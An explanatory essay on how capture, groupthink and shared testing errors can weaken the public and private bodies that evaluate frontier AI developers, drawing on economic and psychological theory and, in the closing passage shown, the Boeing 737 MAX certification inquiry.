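# Groupthink and capture in the bodies that oversee frontier AI developers

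## The oversight bodies and two ways their judgement fails

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. An oversight body is any organisation, public or private, that examines such a company on behalf of other people. Most of these bodies are new. The British and US government institutes, for example, were set up in 2023. Oversight bodies judge matters that outsiders can hardly check, such as whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the public has to take much of their judgement on trust.

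That judgement can fail in two ways. An oversight body can come to serve the companies it examines, or some other narrow group, which economists and political scientists call capture. Or its members can be honest and still overlook the same things because they think alike. The two failures can look the same from outside, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

### Who examines the developers, and what they can compel

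The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release with developers' permission. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but notes that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed this missing power among the gaps in British safeguards. The committee's MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In October, the government had already proposed a clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's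 *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). At the start of December, the Prime Minister was still publicly asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most writing still calls it CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older deals, so all five large American laboratories were taking part. Their participation was voluntary, and the center had no permanent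 legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out. The Commerce Department does have coercive power, and it formally made the decision to block two Anthropic models under export controls. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as peripheral to that decision, and nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to heed its staff. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary and was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A federal task force is due to consider whether the law should require laboratories even to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

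The European Union is the exception. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission does this work through its AI Office. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the Office, and the panel's tasks include grading models' capabilities and setting methods for assessing their risks. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission has appointed the panel's members.

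Several American states have begun to legislate for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what the states have enacted. Illinois goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers there to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. California will designate IVOs through a state agency but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five IVOs, and Virginia is only studying the idea.

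Private evaluators have no power to compel developers. The best known are METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, such groups work when a developer invites them or when it commissions and pays them, and in both cases the developer controls the terms. An arrangement in which a company chooses and pays its own judge is called issuer-pays, after the bond issuers who pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Under a White House accord of the same month, companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports.

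The EU's powers aside, then, a developer in December 2026 shows its unreleased models to examiners because it chooses to, and it can stop.

### Capture, groupthink and correlated errors

Capture steers an oversight body away from the public interest and towards the interest of those it oversees or of another narrow group. Material capture works through money, jobs, access or threats. Its best-known channel is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the industry it oversees. An official may go easy on a company that could hire him later. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions regulators who want to serve the public but back off because an industry might retaliate. If an evaluator's work depends on access that a developer grants voluntarily, the developer could retaliate just by withdrawing it.

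Cultural capture happens without any inducement. The overseer starts to see problems as the industry sees them, has trouble imagining another way, and may not know they have been influenced. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues sort its channels into group identity, relationship networks and status, and call it less clear-cut than other kinds of influence.

Groupthink is a cohesive group's tendency to seek agreement instead of testing its own judgement. Insularity is a body's lack of contact with outside people and evidence that could correct it. Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges all make because they share training, sources or assumptions. These often occur together, but not always. Five evaluators who have never met are not a group and so cannot have groupthink, but they can all miss the same flaw if they learned the same test from the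 same paper.

Suppose two panels of five must each decide whether a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and both wrongly pass it. On the first panel, three members hope for jobs at the company and keep quiet about a worrying result. On the second, nobody wants anything from the company, but all five members trained in the same laboratory and use the same test. That test consists of separate questions, so it misses what a patient user could extract from the model over a week. If both panels then assessed an equally dangerous model from a rival company that had no jobs to offer, the first would be strict, but the second would wrongly pass the model again because its test would still miss the danger.

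The honest panel's size is also less reassuring than it looks, because its members may make the same mistakes. If each of the five members overlooks a given flaw one time in five, and they err independently, all five will overlook it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they always err together, all five will overlook it one time in five, as often as a single member would. An honest panel's errors can also lean towards alarm as easily as towards complacency, whereas a bought panel errs in its patron's favour.

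Which remedy helps depends on which failure a body has. A cooling-off period is a set time during which a body's former staff may not work for a given company, or former industry staff may not judge it. It would restrain panel members who want industry jobs, but it would not help an honest panel whose members think alike. Rotation, the planned replacement of the people or firms that examine a given company, weakens personal ties, but it reduces correlated errors only if the replacements trained elsewhere. External challenge, a standing arrangement in which outsiders test a body's conclusions and the body must answer, is the natural remedy for insularity. It might also expose a captured panel if the outsiders can see the evidence.

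### Developers are not the only possible captors

Carpenter and Moss use "the regulated industry" as shorthand for the groups that might capture a regulator. They note that unions or activists could also do so, for instance if those groups value safety or the environment more than the public does. For AI, the list should also include the regulator's political superiors.

CAISI is the obvious candidate for political capture. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, describes an October plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, described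 a request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, in which case political capture would lead to capture by industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. None of these reports identifies a finding that anyone changed.

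The Burns case supports two opposite readings. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, then in open dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. A government that removes an official over such ties may be protecting the center from capture by a developer. It may equally be retaliating against that developer and taking control of the center for itself. An elected government also has some claim to decide what the public interest is, so its direction of the center is not in itself capture. Carpenter and Moss are less ready to see capture in deregulation that voters have approved than in deregulation that an agency starts on its own.

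A movement with its own view of AI risk could capture an oversight body without any profit motive. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a political philosopher who had worked at the American institute, remarks on the cluster of small AI safety organisations near San Francisco with formal or informal links to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such work, and to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. Kalkar and colleagues speak of "industry and ideological capture" together. They object that current plans for IVOs look at AI mainly through catastrophic risk, and they would not let IVOs decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. A like-minded staff could spend its time on bioweapons tests while nobody looked at, say, software that screens job applicants.

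Whether that is a distortion or a sensible order of priorities depends on what the public interest is, and people who study AI policy disagree about that. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should aim for, and got 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the other answers varied widely.

### The Carpenter and Moss test

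Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily, and they set a high bar on purpose. Under their definition, regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims that this has happened should supply:

1. a defeasible account of the public interest;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
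3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An account is "defeasible" if argument or evidence could defeat it. "AI should be safe" is too vague, because no decision could clearly conflict with it. "No company should release a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons unless its safeguards work" is better, because a critic can dispute it and an investigator can check a given decision against it. Carpenter and Moss ask only that the accuser commit to an account and defend it. They leave open whether majority votes or welfare economists' calculations should settle the matter.

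The shift is harder to establish for AI bodies than for an ordinary regulator. An institute that only tests makes no rules, so its "policy" consists of which tests it runs, how it words its findings and whether it publishes them. There is also no obvious baseline. Much recent capture is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, meaning that firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. No statute sets out how strict AISI and CAISI should be, so the only baseline left is the public interest, and people disagree about what that requires.

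Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it intended to. Scholars of regulatory capture have long quoted an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would lean more towards the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter contains a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, and no evidence of what the commission went on to do.

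Agreement between an overseer and the industry proves even less. If AISI and a developer both call a model safe, the model may be safe, the developer may have known more and persuaded AISI with good evidence, both may have relied on the same faulty test, or AISI may have been captured. The agreement alone does not show which. Nor does it help to show that the industry gains, since nearly every public decision benefits somebody. Reich thinks that voluntary testing was easy to negotiate because it let companies say they were not grading their own homework and gave them some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. All of that could be true even if the institute were entirely honest. A public quarrel with a developer does not prove independence either, because companies can also want strict rules that keep out smaller rivals.

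An obvious objection to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is that hardly any case could meet it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Even in their best example, the defunct board that controlled entry to American air routes, Carpenter and Moss find industry intent hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss real capture, but consider over-diagnosis the more common mistake at present. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, but no separate proof of intent. Even so, most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

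The intent requirement is most restrictive for cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss allow that an official may not notice his own drift, but they still require evidence that firms set out to shape his outlook for private gain. If an institute's staff share the developers' assumptions only because both groups attended the same few graduate programmes, this test does not count it as capture, though the public is no better protded. Such a case belongs with insularity and correlated errors. The test guards well against loose accusations, but a body that is not captured by this definition may still judge badly.

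Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. An institute that softened one finding in ten and reported the rest faithfully would be weakly captured and worth reforming.

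Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the test. Theory can show that a mechanism is possible and what it would predict, but not that it operates anywhere. Official inquiries into accidents and bank failures can obtain internal documents and question those involved, so they have the best chance of finding intent and action. However, each inquiry covers a single disaster, and its investigators already know the outcome. Statistical studies of careers and pay can reveal a shift across thousands of decisions, but a correlation between lenient inspectors and later industry jobs doesn't establish intent. Experiments can isolate a cause by assigning people to conditions at random, but the stakes are usually much smaller than a career. The record of the AI bodies themselves is the most direct evidence but also the most limited, since it covers about three years and relies in places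 on anonymous officials. There is also no accepted scale for assessing that record. According to an essay in ProMarket, regulation in general lacks both metrics for capture and qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

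## Theories of why overseers side with industry or think alike

Economists who study capture have focused on material motives. In their accounts, a few companies organise better than a scattered public, or one company rewards an official for keeping quiet. Legal scholars and psychologists have described failures that involve no payment. The amount of harm that correlated errors do is a statistical question.

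### Concentrated gains, dispersed costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". He was arguing against the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Later writers treat the article as the classic statement of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

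One of his examples was the quota system that limited American oil imports. By his figures, it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, let alone pay a lobbyist. The industry gained less in total, since the quotas were worth the same to it as $2.5 billion in cash. But if a hundred companies had split that equally, each would have gained $25 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying.

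Stigler did not expect elections to correct the imbalance. In a market, a traveller who prefers trains to planes shows it by buying a ticket, and people who never travel have no say. A political decision binds everyone at once, so even people who know and care nothing about it take part. Voters can't hold a referendum on every quota and subsidy, so they give representatives wide discretion. A representative who turned down ten industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him. The people who lose a little from each favour would not defend him, because most of them would never have noticed. Industries can also offer a party the votes and resources it needs, including campaign money, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that concentrated industries do this best, because fewer companies can leave the work to others, but he admitted he had no satisfactory theory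 of how groups organise.

Stigler also predicted what industries would ask for. A cash subsidy attracts new rivals who want a share, so established firms prefer rules that keep rivals out. The board that licensed American airlines had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argues that rules can protect health or safety and still favour large firms. Big drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small ones can, and many small American banks closed or sold up because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. For AI, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite, that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Stigler's mechanism could produce either outcome, depending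 on what the best-organised companies want.

His own statistical evidence was thin. He looked at American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to limit competition from trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long (so trucks threatened railways less) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He then tested whether large and urban occupations had obtained licensing laws earlier, but 13 of his 22 coefficients were not statistically significant. Such tests can only show that interests and outcomes are correlated. ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

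The logic broadly applies to frontier AI. A handful of developers would gain directly from lenient testing, while strict testing would somewhat lower everyone else's risk of harm. A catastrophe could cost each person far more than $25, but its probability is small and disputed, so an ordinary voter still has little reason to read an evaluation report. Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators. He thought criticising a railway commission for favouring railways was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, getting a different kind of commission would require changing its political support and rewarding its members on some basis other than their services to the industry. He did not explain how a company gets an individual official to overlook problems.

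### The price of an honest report

Jean Tirole, a French economist, approached that problem through the theory of organisations. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that when a supervisor and the people under supervision form a coalition, the organisation may get much less supervision and much less information. Working with Jean-Jacques Laffont, he then built a model of regulation on the same idea. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, which a journal published in 1991, describe a monopoly firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The model runs as follows:

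1. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows for certain which. Congress sees the firm's costs but not how hard its managers try to cut them. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, take things easy and keep the difference.
2. The agency investigates. With some probability it finds proof of what the technology is like, and otherwise it finds nothing.
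3. Congress sets the firm's contract and the agency's pay, including any reward for proof.
4. The firm may offer the agency favours in return for silence.
5. The agency reports. It can hand over its proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

Hiding the proof helps the firm only when the agency has found that the technology is efficient. The firm's stake, *S*, is the extra profit it would lose if the agency reported this. Favours are worth less to the official than they cost the firm. A bribe may lead to prosecution, for instance, and an official would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ measures the waste. The firm will not spend more than *S*, so the most it can offer is worth *S*/(1 + λ) to the agency. Congress can get an honest report by paying the agency at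 least that much.

In AI, the three roles could be filled by a developer, a testing institute and a government. Suppose the institute finds that an unreleased model would help people build a weapon. Hiding this finding is worth 100 to the developer, but each unit the developer spends on favours is worth only 0.1 to the institute's staff (λ = 9). The developer could spend up to 100, which would be worth 10 to the staff, so honest reporting needs a reward of at least 10. A reward of 5 would be enough if hiding the finding were worth only 50 to the developer, or if stricter ethics rules halved the value of each favour to the staff. The government pays only when the institute reports a bad finding, so if one evaluation in five turned up such a finding, the reward of 10 would cost it 2 per evaluation on average.

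Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes uncommon and put more weight on regulators' hope of a later job with the firm. They also mention friendships, a firm's restraint in publicly criticising the agency, and its support for politicians with influence over the agency. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm might prefer jobs to bribes. A bribe is secret, but current regulators can see the firm hire a lenient former regulator and learn that it rewards leniency.

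In Laffont and Tirole's main result, nobody exchanges favours, because Congress has already paid enough to prevent it. The harm comes from the contract Congress uses to give the firm less to hide, which pays an inefficient firm something closer to a refund of its costs. An efficient firm then gains less by posing as an inefficient one, but inefficient firms try less hard to cut costs, and prices rise. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that exist to prevent it as the bulk underneath. A government could do something similar for AI by requiring the same expensive safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever the tests found. Developers would have no reason to suppress a report, but the makers of harmless models would pay for safeguards they did not need.

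Two of Laffont and Tirole's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that Congress is benevolent, which they concede is an oversimplification. A government that wants good news about a domestic company will not pay for bad news. The second is that the overseer has hard evidence. An AI institute might have some, such as a recording of a model breaking into a secure server. But whether a set of chemistry answers would help a novice is a matter of judgement, and a government that paid for alarming judgements would soon receive too many of them.

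### Capture without a bribe

The collusion model assumes an official who knows the truth and hides it, but *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) considers officials who believe what they say. James Kwak, a law professor, wanted to know why American bank regulators spent two decades loosening rules in ways that the banks favoured. The regulators had respectable arguments. Free markets might well have made credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad when it was made. But other people disputed those arguments at the time, and Kwak thought that reasoning and self-interest together did not fully explain why the regulators kept siding with the banks. He proposed the three further channels that Wei and colleagues later applied to AI: identity, status and relationships.

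Shared identity makes people trust each other more, even when chance has put them in the same group. Kwak cites a study of Swiss officer trainees, who trusted members of their own platoon more than others although the army had formed the platoons at random. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so a regulator who met a bank's representative was often meeting a former colleague. Before 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task, and few people became bank regulators to defend borrowers. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank by the team that was setting up a new consumer agency. An employee of the bank's existing regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

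People tend to defer to and imitate those with high status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before 2008, finance had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel laureates. Kwak describes a regulator who cannot follow the mathematics of a new risk model. The old rule is plainly wrong, because it treats every mortgage as exactly half as risky as a commercial loan. The new model is untested, but famous economists support it. Siding with the economists may be sensible, and it also feels sophisticated. In seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named status as a way AI companies influence American policy.

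Relationships matter because people dislike disappointing those they will meet again. Kwak quotes a blogger who left a meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little." Such pressure could favour any group, but industry has more people to send to meetings. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator said that probably more than 90 per cent of its roughly 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

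These channels don't always favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Some critics accuse the agency of being captured by environmental groups. Kwak expects industry to have the most influence where regulators resemble its representatives and mix with them, where the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technical and it is hard to tell who would benefit. Frontier AI companies have the status and the sense of purpose, and their work is highly technical.

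Cultural capture is very hard to prove because people can give reasons for their beliefs, and an observer can rarely tell whether those reasons or social influence produced them. Kwak accepts this. He also notes that identity, status and friendship existed long before the banks won looser rules, so they cannot by themselves explain the timing. He argues that these influences grew stronger because finance had become more complex and far better paid. That is plausible, but the theory could fit almost any outcome. It is useful in practice because, unlike the collusion model, it implies that rewarding honest reporting would not change what an official with the industry's outlook reports, since he is already reporting honestly.

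### Groupthink

Kwak's channels connect overseers to the industry, but colleagues can also mislead each other without the industry's influence. Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, made this argument in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised 1982). He studied American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with decisions he thought the government had made well, such as the Marshall Plan.

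Janis's main condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members like the group and want to stay in it. Cohesion alone does not produce groupthink, so he added two other kinds of condition. The first is faults in how the group works: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no habit of methodical search, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The second is stress from an outside threat or a recent failure, when members see little hope of a better plan than the leader's. A member with doubts then keeps them private so as not to seem disloyal, and the others take the silence for agreement. Each becomes less willing to object, and soon the members believe they all agree. Some may even shield the leader from unwelcome information, and Janis called these members "mindguards".

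Janis's conditions could arise in a hypothetical small team of model evaluators who have a week before a release, whose director has told the minister that the model looks fine, and whose one member with a worrying result ran her test only twice. The main criticism of Janis is that his cases do not establish that these conditions lead to groupthink. He picked decisions that he already knew had ended badly, then looked for symptoms in accounts mostly written after the failure. Nobody counted the close-knit, isolated groups that decided well, or the quarrelsome ones that failed. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reviewed Janis's best-known cases using records that had become available over two decades. He thought that presidents' political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions better than a wish for harmony did. Janis's conditions are best read as hypotheses, some of which psychologists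 have since tested in the laboratory.

His advice is still worth trying because it takes little effort to follow. Leaders should hold back their own view at the start, outside experts should attend and challenge the members, someone should argue the opposite case, and separate groups should work on the same question.

### When judges share their mistakes

Separate groups help only if they make different mistakes, and simple statistics shows how much that matters. Let *n* judges each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a novice could carry out an attack with a model's help. Each judge's error has the same variance, σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

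σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors were independent, *r* would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. The judges are therefore as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding judges would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the same ten judges would count as about 5.3. This calculation covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If all ten judges underestimate the danger by the same amount, their average will be too low by that amount.

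Evaluators often face a yes-or-no question instead. Suppose that each one misses a certain kind of danger 30 per cent of the time, and that one alarm is enough to stop a release. Three independent evaluators will all miss the danger in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that half the time the three in effect share one judgement, perhaps because they all ran the same published test. They will all miss the danger in 30 per cent of those cases and 2.7 per cent of the rest, or about 16 per cent overall.

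| Number of evaluators | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if they share one judgement a quarter of the time | All miss it, if they share one judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 7.7% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

If evaluators share a judgement half the time, increasing their number from three to ten barely helps. Reducing the sharing to a quarter of the time helps much more and needs no extra staff. Independence matters most when a single well-founded objection can stop a release. If stopping it takes a majority of three evaluators, the danger gets through 22 per cent of the time when they are independent and 26 per cent when they share a judgement half the time.

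Nobody knows how correlated AI evaluators' errors are. Evaluators could estimate this by testing models with deliberately planted flaws and checking whether they all miss the same ones. Without such a check, it is hard to interpret a statement that five organisations examined a model and found no problem.

### Remedies that pull against each other

Laffont and Tirole's first recommendation is to lower the stakes, so that a company gains less from a hidden report. But giving a regulator more power raises the stakes. If a regulator could ban a model outright, as British MPs have proposed, a developer might lose a whole product over a bad report, where now it suffers some embarrassment. If that raised the stakes tenfold, the reward needed for honest reporting would also rise tenfold. A government that gives an institute real powers without better pay, secure jobs or tighter ethics rules therefore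 gives companies more reason to try to influence it.

Another approach is to divide oversight among several regulators. *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Laffont and David Martimort, shows that splitting tasks and information among self-interested regulators can reduce each one's scope for collusion and leave the public better off. The proof assumes that the regulators propose the secret deals and that the firm accepts them regardless of its circumstances. Competition between regulators also protects the public only if companies cannot choose among them. Kwak describes an American savings-bank regulator that was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have attracted them by promising lax treatment.

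Dividing the work also makes it harder to guard against shared mistakes. Laffont and Martimort would give each overseer a different piece of the job, but protection against correlated errors requires several overseers to do the same piece by different methods. If one body tests what a model knows about pathogens and another tests whether its safeguards hold, neither has much to offer a developer seeking favorable treatment. But nobody checks either body's work, and both may miss a danger that depends on the model's knowledge and its safeguards together. A government with few experts has to choose between dividing the work and duplicating it, while one with plenty could do both.

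In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. According to Kwak, the group gets full access to the regulatory process and legal standing to act against violations itself. Groups compete for the role, so a company that wins over one still faces others. Tripartism addresses the problem Stigler identified by giving the scattered public a full-time representative, and it breaks up the kind of close-knit circle Janis described.

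Laffont and Tirole give a reason for caution. In one version of their model, a polluting factory and environmentalists both try to influence the agency, and their pressures add up. The factory wants Congress to be badly informed so that it can keep its extra profit. The environmentalists want the same, because a badly informed Congress orders less production, which causes less pollution. Provided that the factory cannot close, stronger environmentalists even leave it with higher profits. An AI safety group might likewise prefer alarming uncertainty to a reassuring test result. Laffont and Tirole allow an exception for watchdog groups, which bring in information of their own and check the agency. Their companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), analyses public hearings in which such groups can contest a rule from a regulator who may side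 with industry. Tripartism therefore suits groups that can test models themselves better than groups that only lobby. These groups also need funding, and few members of the public will pay for them, which is the problem Stigler described.

Kwak's preferred remedies for cultural capture include recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing official devil's advocates. He also suggests review by outside academics, but he does not expect criticism alone to achieve much. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial innovation was making the system less stable. Senior figures attacked his argument, and the central bank, which was not obliged to answer him, did not change its policy.

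All of these remedies put some distance between overseers and the industry, so overseers learn less from it. Kwak warns that the close contact behind cultural capture also helps regulators and companies share information. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, because regulators need the expertise. Laffont and Tirole note that limits on officials' later employment are costly when experts are scarce. Theorists also disagree about those limits. Kwak would lengthen the period during which former regulators may not lobby their old agency, to weaken the sense that both sides belong to one group. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban on later industry jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported. Their model covers officials who trade leniency for jobs, but not those who share the industry's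 outlook. Statistical studies of regulators' careers test both explanations.

An institute close to the developers can warn the public of more dangers than a distant one, even if it suppresses some of what it finds. Suppose the close institute finds 80 per cent of serious dangers, while the distant one finds only 50 per cent but reports them all. The close institute gives more warnings as long as it suppresses fewer than three-eighths of its findings. A single examiner with a mild bias may therefore be better than an unbiased one who knows less, and a government that can afford only one institute should be slow to exclude everyone who has worked in the industry.

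When there are several examiners, independent judgement can make up for lower individual accuracy. The three like-minded evaluators in the earlier example each miss a danger 30 per cent of the time, and all three miss it about 16 per cent of the time. Three outsiders who judge independently could each miss it up to 55 per cent of the time and do equally well as a group. A pair of one insider and one such outsider could also match them, since 0.3 × 0.55 is about 16 per cent. However, the outsider would raise more false alarms, and the pair works only if the outsider sees the same evidence and can raise an alarm without the insider's consent.

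## What official inquiries found in nuclear power, banking and aviation

Official inquiries let us test some of these theories against real failures. Four of them examined why an overseer had missed or tolerated a danger. They covered the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, Japan's nuclear regulators before the Fukushima accident, bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the International Monetary Fund's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. Boeing paid many of the people who checked its work, while hardly anyone at the IMF stood to gain from being wrong.

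### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing's "authorised representatives" are Boeing employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which oversees the FAA, investigated for about 18 months, holding five hearings, collecting some 600,000 pages of documents and interviewing about two dozen Boeing and FAA employees. In the final report, published in September 2020, the committee's Democratic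 majority blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing, the conflict of interest in having Boeing employees represent the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers.

Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 show how the conflict worked. The staff present worried that if they described MCAS as a new function, the FAA might ask for more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative, whose job was to make judgements for the FAA, agreed to this and so helped to decide how much the FAA would be told.

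The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

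This is unusually good evidence of intent and action by the industry, which Carpenter and Moss ask for. But a company can deceive even an honest regulator by hiding a fact from it, so deception is different from capture. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The House majority later thought the process itself was defective if it could approve this aircraft without anyone breaking its rules. They also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. That dispute is closer to capture, since the managers knew about the engineers' objections.

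### A ministry that promoted nuclear power and policed it

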